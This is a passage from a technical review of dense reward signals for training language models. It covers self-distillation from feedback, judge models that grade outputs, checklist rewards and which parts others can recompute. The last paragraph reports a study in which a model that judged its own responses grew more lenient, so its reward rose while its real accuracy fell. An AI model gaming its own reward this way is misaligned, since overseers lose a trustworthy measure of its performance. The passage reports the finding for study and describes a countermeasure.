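4. Tokens that have become less probable get a negative advantage, and tokens that have become more probable get a positive one.

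For a possible next token, the advantage is

ln(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

In one example, a model asked to list the numbers up to n wrote code that ended the range at n + 1. The feedback was "Don't include n." When the model reread its code with this feedback, it assigned a much lower probability to the part that made the range too long, while the probabilities of most other tokens hardly changed.

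Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many programs. Training ran a random half of each problem's private tests, and the evaluation used the private tests for the same problems, so these scores don't measure accuracy on new problems.

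SDPO changes both what the trainer observes and how many scores it produces. To separate the two effects, one experiment averaged all the token advantages in a program into one number, as sparse in time as GRPO's reward. This version still beat GRPO, so the richer observation helped by itself. Scoring each position separately did better still.

A correct program from the same group was more useful feedback than the error message, however. In shorter runs, accuracy reached 39.9% with only the message, 42.6% with only the correct program, and 48.3% with both. An ordinary pass/fail check can identify the correct program. The comparison suggests that a successful attempt is often more useful for understanding a failure than the error message is, although a message is available even when every attempt fails.

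SDPO can also work when the checker reports only right or wrong, by showing the model a correct solution. On science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. The gains varied, and GRPO scored higher in biology with both models tested.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to work out what it did wrong. It beat GRPO only slightly with the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The teacher also has to change slowly. When the teacher always matched the latest student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down, while a teacher frozen at the start reached 48.8%.

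*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to GPU kernels and found no benefit from execution feedback. The average score was 26.3% with feedback and 30.4% without it. Results varied widely between the three runs of each version, but the version with feedback scored 3 to 5 points lower in every pair. One explanation the paper gives is that a task with a continuous speed score already provides enough detail.

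*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model write a second answer after reading the feedback, instead of rescoring the first as SDPO does. It then trains the model to produce the improved answer on its first try, without feedback. This requires generating more text than SDPO does, but the trainer can check whether the second answer is better.

### Language models as judges

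For tasks without a checker, developers often ask a language model to grade the output. A judge that picks one score from a short scale gives many outputs the same grade. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found ties in 27% of comparisons between attempts at terminal tasks. Its method instead averages 20 possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. If the judge gives 60% to a score of 15 and 40% to a score of 10, the result is 13 instead of 15.

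The finer scale preserves uncertainty that a single score discards, though it gives the judge no new information about the attempt. The judge rated a successful attempt above a failed one 73.1% of the time with the coarsest scale and 77.5% with the 20-level scale, so it was still wrong in more than a fifth of the comparisons.

Kwok and colleagues also used the judge as a dense reward. Compared with a sparse reward, it made training about 1.8 times as sample-efficient on robot tasks, but only about 1.1 times on MATH with Qwen3-8B and GRPO. The small gain in mathematics makes sense because an answer key already provides an easy and reliable check there.

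The reported evidence that the judge can follow progress step by step is a correlation of 0.966 between the order of the steps in robot tasks and the judge's scores. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a score that simply counted the steps would have a perfect correlation but would not distinguish useful steps from wasted ones.

Another way to get more detail from a judge is to ask about one requirement at a time. In *Soft-SVeRL*, a language model turns each prompt into a checklist, a judge answers yes or no for each item, and the reward is the share of items met. This raised scores on IFEval, an instruction-following test, by up to 11.1 points. A program can check IFEval's constraints exactly, so measuring the improvement doesn't depend on the judge's opinion.

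Averaging several verdicts reduces random error, but partial credit adds systematic error if the goal is to meet every requirement. Suppose a judge is right about each item 90% of the time, and a response meets nine of ten requirements. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, although it deserves 0 because it misses one requirement. *Soft-SVeRL* proves a condition under which a checklist gives a more accurate update than one overall yes-or-no judgment. This condition is harder to satisfy when a response comes closer to meeting every requirement. In this example, it holds only if the overall judgment would wrongly approve at least 70% of such responses, whereas 9% is enough for a response that meets two of the ten requirements.

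Bansal and colleagues trained a policy to rewrite questions so that a search engine finds better passages. The reward is a weighted average of two scores. A program computes the first from whether the passages contain the known answer and how high they rank. A frozen language model provides the second by grading the rewrite from 0 to 2 on four criteria, which the researchers drew from expert comments on about 100 examples.

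With this reward, scores varied within 44% of the groups, compared with 6.5% under a binary reward, and search results improved by up to 6.7%. Only 18% of groups failed completely under the binary reward. If that figure comes from the same runs, about three quarters of the groups must have succeeded completely, so the graded reward mostly helped rank successes.

Although the paper is about finance, its experiments use Natural Questions, a general question-answering dataset with known answers. The passage score is graded and can be verified without a judge, so part of the extra detail was available without giving up verifiability.

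### What others can recompute

The methods in this section divide the work between checkers and models in different ways:

| Method | What others can verify | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| HERO | Which answers the checker accepted | The ranking of answers with the same verdict |
| On-policy distillation | Only the arithmetic on the two models' probabilities | The teacher's view of every token |
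| Large model first, then distillation | The rewards that trained the large model | The large model's view of every token |
| SDPO | Test results and error messages | The model's reading of the feedback |
| Checklist judge | The averaging of the verdicts | The checklist and each verdict |
| Rubric with a search score | The search score | The grades for the rewrite |

Others can at least repeat a frozen model's scoring and get nearly the same numbers, so they can confirm that the trainer used the scores it reported. If the scoring model changes during training, they would also need its saved parameters from every step.

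If the judge changes during training, the reward can also rise without the policy improving. *Soft-SVeRL* tested this by having one model write and judge the responses. The model could earn more reward by writing better responses or by judging more leniently, and it became more lenient. Its accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while its measured reward rose. To prevent this, *Soft-SVeRL* kept training the judge on examples with known verdicts and penalized it for approving checklist items indiscriminately.
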